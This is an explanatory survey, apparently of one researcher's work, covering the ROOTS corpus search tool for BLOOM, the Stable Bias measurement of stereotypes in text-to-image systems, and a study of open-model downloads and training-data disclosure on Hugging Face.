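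If a user puts the query in quotation marks, the tool looks for that exact text with a suffix array. This is an alphabetical list of every ending of a text, with the position where each ending starts. For the word "banana", the list is:

| Ending | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

A search for "an" starts in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. The two endings that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the search finds both occurrences together, at positions 4 and 2. Doubling the length of the text adds only about one step to the search, which makes the method practical for very large corpora. The ROOTS tool matches text exactly, including capitals and punctuation, so its counts can miss slightly different copies of a passage.

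Before displaying any result, the tool masks email addresses and other personal details it recognises. This was necessary because the stored corpus still contained the details that BigScience had masked for BLOOM's training. Users can also flag a result and explain why it may violate someone's privacy or copyright.

### What searches of ROOTS found

The most useful finding concerned XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. A search of ROOTS led to the conclusion that nobody should use XNLI to evaluate BLOOM, because BLOOM's training data included test material. This benchmark contamination, a form of train-test leakage, casts doubt on any score BLOOM gets on XNLI. But Piktus and colleagues only link to a social media post as evidence and do not estimate how much the contamination raised BLOOM's scores. The retrieval experiments show that the effect of overlap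 can be small.

In other searches, the team found Danish and Ukrainian text in the corpus, although neither language is among the official 46. They also found at least five snippets falsely arguing that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. One example proves that such text is present, but doesn't show how common it is or whether it affected the model.

The Shakespeare example is weaker evidence. BLOOM correctly completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears in at least 47 sources in ROOTS, but failed to complete a less famous quotation from *Macbeth*, which appears in at least seven. This fits earlier research in which models were more likely to memorise text that appeared more often in their training data. But two quotations cannot establish that pattern, and they also differ in length and wording.

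The team also tested BLOOM for a known bias. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, continued "Two Muslims walked into..." with violence in 66% of cases. BLOOM mentioned guns or death in 4 of 10 completions, so it could produce the stereotype, but ten completions are too few to show that it did so less often than GPT-3. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

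A search for the longer phrase returned academic papers about this bias. A search for "Two Muslims" alone returned many OSCAR passages about violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia and other sources were more varied. This suggests that web text contributed to the stereotype. To test that, researchers would have to train a comparable model without those passages.

### Whether search gives people control

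Piktus and colleagues suggest that people could use the tool to check whether ROOTS contains their writing or personal details and then ask for removal. The ability to search was valuable because most language model developers offered nothing similar. The Decoder's *Dataset search engine aims to increase transparency of language models* reported that searches had turned up sensitive data and racist expressions.

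Removal was much less certain, because no one had a duty to act on a flag. The BigScience body meant to handle removal requests operated only during the workshop. The flags were intended mainly for research on data governance, though the paper says future projects with the same data hosts could use them to honour requests.

Removal from ROOTS would not have changed BLOOM either, since the model was already trained. The ROOTS tool helped people discover a problem but did not let them fix it. The authors acknowledge that the tool also carried a risk, since someone with bad intentions could use it to gather scattered information about a person.

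### Making such tools easier to build

Building the ROOTS tool required experience with Pyserini, a toolkit for retrieval research. Four members of the Pyserini team advised on the ROOTS tool, then joined Akiki, Piktus and Potthast to write *Spacerini* (Akiki, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023). Spacerini connects Pyserini to Hugging Face's platform, with functions for loading a dataset, preparing and indexing its text, and putting a search page online. Akiki and colleagues demonstrated it with 13 search engines. They intended it for researchers who want to inspect a training corpus, present a new retrieval method or reproduce someone else's work.

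GAIA Search, which the csauthors.net index lists among Akiki's 2023 papers, also combined Pyserini with Hugging Face. Its search engine covered four large text collections, so researchers could examine a dataset before training on it.

The ROOTS tool displayed a runtime error on its Hugging Face page, *roots-search*, in May 2026, and its code had not changed for about three years. An undated copy of the page lists the tool as paused and includes a user's question: "Is this tool down for good?" It is unclear whether GAIA Search or the 13 Spacerini demonstrations still run. The code for Spacerini and the ROOTS tool is public, but restoring the ROOTS search would also require access to the corpus and several terabytes of storage.

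Newer tools can search much larger corpora. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2024, uses suffix arrays to count exact phrases in trillions of tokens, usually in a fraction of a second. The institute's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, uses Infini-gram to show users, within seconds, which parts of an answer from one of its OLMo models appear word for word in the model's training data. With the ROOTS tool, users had to choose each search phrase themselves. OLMoTrace works only because the institute has full access to the training data, and a match does not prove that the model took its answer from that passage.

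## Measuring image bias and the openness of AI models

Text-to-image systems produce a picture from a written description. A request for "a lawyer" doesn't specify the lawyer's appearance, and the details a system adds can repeat or exaggerate stereotypes. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues developed a way to measure this in *Stable Bias* (2023).

Counting how many of the pictured lawyers are women, or Black, requires guessing, because the people in these pictures don't exist and have no gender or ethnicity. Even for real people, appearance does not settle either question. Labelers usually choose from a short list of categories, and earlier researchers had often allowed only two genders.

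The pictures have features that viewers associate with gender or ethnicity, so the team compared pictures of each profession with those the same systems made for descriptions such as "woman" or "Black man" to see which they most resembled.

### How the method works

The team tested three leading systems of early 2023: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's Dall-E 2. They wrote 68 identity prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", combining 17 options for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person". Each system made ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 2,040 across the three systems.

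BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, then turned each picture into a list of numbers. The team gave it the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" so that the numbers would depend mainly on the person rather than the background. A clustering algorithm sorted the 2,040 pictures into 24 groups of similar images.

The team did not set the clusters' meanings in advance but described each one by the most common words in the prompts that produced its images. Cluster 4, for example, came mostly from prompts with "man" or no gender word, and with "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity word.

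Finally, the systems made pictures for 146 professions, from prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity, and the team assigned each picture to one of the 24 clusters. Each system made 210 pictures for "laboratory technician". Cluster 4 received 40.1% of all the profession pictures. The four main clusters dominated by the word "woman" together received 25.5%.

### Results for the three systems

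To compare the pictures with the real workforce, the team ranked the professions by their share of women in US labour statistics and divided them into five equal groups. It then calculated how many pictures in each group fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Professions, by share of women | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Dall-E 2 |
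|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In the bottom row, women hold 86.8% of the jobs. The "woman" clusters contained 83.0% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The gap was 8.5 points for Stable Diffusion 2 and 30.5 points for Dall-E 2.

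All three systems had larger gaps in the professions with the most even gender balance. Women hold 47.1% of the jobs in this middle group, but only 6.0% of Dall-E 2's pictures for those jobs fell into the "woman" clusters. Stable Diffusion 2 did worse than its predecessor in every group.

The team repeated the exercise for Black workers, whose share rises from 4.7% in the lowest fifth of professions to 22.1% in the highest. The share of pictures in clusters associated with "Black" rose from 6.6% to 16.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but stayed between 3.4% and 5.3% for Dall-E 2.

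These percentages are not shares of women or Black people, because some "woman" clusters also contain many pictures from "non-binary" prompts, and one of the "Black" clusters also features Southeast Asian and Indigenous prompts. A system that matched the workforce exactly might therefore not match the labour statistics in this table. The differences between the three systems are more reliable because the same clusters apply to all of them.

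A simpler check gave the same ranking of the three models. The team had a model caption the profession pictures and counted the gendered words. Among captions with gendered words, 38% referred to women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for Dall-E 2. Women made up an average of 47% of the workers in these professions.

Luccioni and colleagues then applied the cluster method to 11 more systems, chosen from the most downloaded on Hugging Face. All were adaptations of Stable Diffusion, yet the diversity of their images varied, and a system could do better on gender without doing better on ethnicity. Later training evidently affects diversity, as does the original model.

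### Tools for looking at the pictures

The team also published interactive tools, because some stereotypes are easier to see than to count. The Diffusion Bias Explorer shows the three systems' pictures for a profession side by side. Another tool averages the faces for each profession, and a sharp average suggests that the faces are very similar.

The third kind is closest to Akiki's work on search. A user picks a picture and retrieves others with similar colours or structure. To compare structure, the tool treats small visual patterns like words and gives rarer ones more weight, much as BM25 does with text. The searches turned up many stereotypical Native American headdresses, as well as firefighters in red and nurses in blue.

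### Limits of the study

The list of ethnicities started from the US census, and the professions and workforce figures are also American. The authors acknowledge this Western focus. They also say that none of them has a primary academic background in the relevant social sciences, so they apparently did not count Akiki's background in anthropology.

The models used for measurement have biases too. Almost 98% of the captions contained a gendered word, and none contained "non-binary", although the team had tried to avoid forcing people into two categories. The team treats the captions as one source of evidence and does not assume they are correct. The clusters avoid explicit labels, but they still depend on which people BLIP represents as similar.

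Dall-E 2 posed a separate problem because outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service. In July 2022 OpenAI had announced a technique to make Dall-E 2's pictures more diverse, and many people suspected that the technique secretly added words to users' prompts. The team could not check this, or even confirm that the model stayed the same from one day to the next. Their results therefore describe the service as customers found it in early 2023, not the underlying model on its own.

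### Workforce statistics as a standard

Comparing generated pictures with the workforce does not show where a bias came from. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that this comparison cannot distinguish a model that exaggerates its training data from one that copies them faithfully. They also found that the settings used to generate pictures can raise or lower bias without any change to the model.

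Some researchers also question whether pictures should match the workforce at all. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) don't recommend demographic accuracy as the goal. They give the example of US lawyers, about 5% of whom are Black. A system that reproduced this figure would be accurate but would also repeat the effects of past exclusion. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise call US labour statistics a practical proxy, not a universal target for fairness.

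*BAFIS* (2026) compares several image systems with German employment figures and, unlike earlier work with US figures, reports no increase in gender bias relative to the workforce. The choice of country may explain the difference, but so could the use of different systems.

For *Stable Bias*, the workforce is most useful as a fixed reference point. Comparing the images with it shows that Dall-E 2 made mixed-gender professions look overwhelmingly male, which is hard to defend because it neither matches the workforce nor represents men and women equally.

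### What later studies found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find strong biases, but not always the same ones. Most of these studies assign gender and race labels, by hand or with software, a practice *Stable Bias* tried to avoid, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The share classified as men was 77% for versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% for SDXL and fell to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The newest version did much better on teachers and social workers but worse on pilots, showing 98% of them as men. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but no more than 18% of the scientists in any version's pictures.

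In a side test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, men made up about 70% of the pictures for five occupations, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion models. The test used only 20 pictures per occupation, so it is weak evidence that the OpenAI model was less biased.

Commercial systems can have opposite gender defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from four neutral prompts, such as "a person". Software classified 94% of the people from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 71% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. It classified about 96% of the people from both systems as white. Wording also had a large effect. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 73% of the time for "someone".

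Systems can also depict gender more evenly in groups than in individuals. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university course topics. When GPT Image 2 drew one person, it drew a man in 125 of 134 pictures (93%). In pictures of several people, about 52% were men. Men make up about 74% of US computer science undergraduates. The single-person result is based on few prompts, with ten pictures each, and for most topics every single-person picture showed a man.

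Racial bias seems to be more persistent than sex bias. Luo and colleagues tested eight older models and found that most were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. One model, PixArt, drew "an attractive person" as white and young every time.

Mucher and colleagues tested three newer systems with 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and compared the results with US census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people relative to the census for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall, partly because it drew more Asian people. But it also produced the widest range of skin tones, which a single score for distance from the census would not capture. Another AI model assigned the race labels, and its agreement with human reviewers was poor for Hispanic people.

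Asking image models for diversity does not reliably correct bias, and can replace one uniform set of pictures with another. In the pilot study *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added diversity instructions to prompts for five occupations, with ten pictures per condition. The share of women rose from 0% to 100% in Grok-2's pictures of chief executives and software engineers, and from 0% to 90% in Imagen 4's pictures of software engineers. FLUX's changes were generally smaller.

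### What people download from Hugging Face

*Stable Bias* could draw more confident conclusions about Stable Diffusion than about Dall-E 2 because Stable Diffusion was open. But there are degrees of openness. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but it counts as open-source under the Open Source Initiative's definition only if its developers also provide sufficiently detailed information about the training data.

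In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to find out which models people downloaded and how open those models were. Akiki led the work on the data pipeline and extracted the models' metadata from the platform. The study covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025.

Raw download counts can be misleading, so the team adjusted them in several ways:

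- They counted no more than one download per user per day.
- They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed over half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of downloads.
- For many comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.
- In some analyses, they credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

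The age limit removes a lot of automated traffic, but it also removes genuine use of older models and so favours developers with recent releases.

### Concentration and the rise of China

To measure how far a few developers dominate, the team used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the two smaller developers merged, the index would rise to 0.50. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with many tiny developers scores close to 0. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the index mostly reflects the market leaders.

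Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell sharply after Stable Diffusion's release led thousands of hobbyists and online groups to publish their own adaptations. It started to rise again in 2025, largely because of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and US developers 15.8%. Over the whole period, the US had 27.5% and China 6.3%.

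China's recent lead is small, and 57.6% of downloads in the same ranking were of models published by unaffiliated users or international online groups, which the team did not assign to any country. Many of these publishers repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Assigning these downloads to the original developers' countries could widen or reverse China's lead.

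### The decline in available training data

The study's most important finding for Akiki's work on open data is that a falling share of downloads goes to models with available training data:

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

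The paper's text gives the 2025 figure as 39% and reports that downloads of merely open-weight models overtook those of open-source models for the first time that year. Whether they did depends on how one counts, because the Open Source Initiative's definition requires information about the data but not the data themselves. If the first two rows both count as disclosed, the 2025 result is practically a tie, with 42.7% disclosed and 43.1% undisclosed, so the long decline is much clearer than the overtaking.

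Part of the decline may also reflect a change in what people download. Until 2022, most downloads were of small models, such as BERT, for classifying or comparing text. Text and image generators later took a larger share. The figures therefore don't prove that individual developers became more secretive.

These percentages come from a smaller sample than the country shares. The team took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded each model's training data, design and access conditions by hand. The results are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of less popular models, which may be more or less open.

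### What downloads cannot show

Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers. The records also leave out models used through a developer's own website and models that were no longer public when the team collected the data. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend using their figures to study broad trends and relative popularity, not to measure market power precisely.

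The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of very large models produced most of the increase in the mean, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical download.

The study's data end in August 2025, so they cannot show whether China stayed ahead or training data became even scarcer in 2026. The team also launched a public dashboard to follow the market. It uses Hugging Face's public counts, which are less precise than the internal records, so a small difference between the dashboard and the paper would not be good evidence of a new trend.
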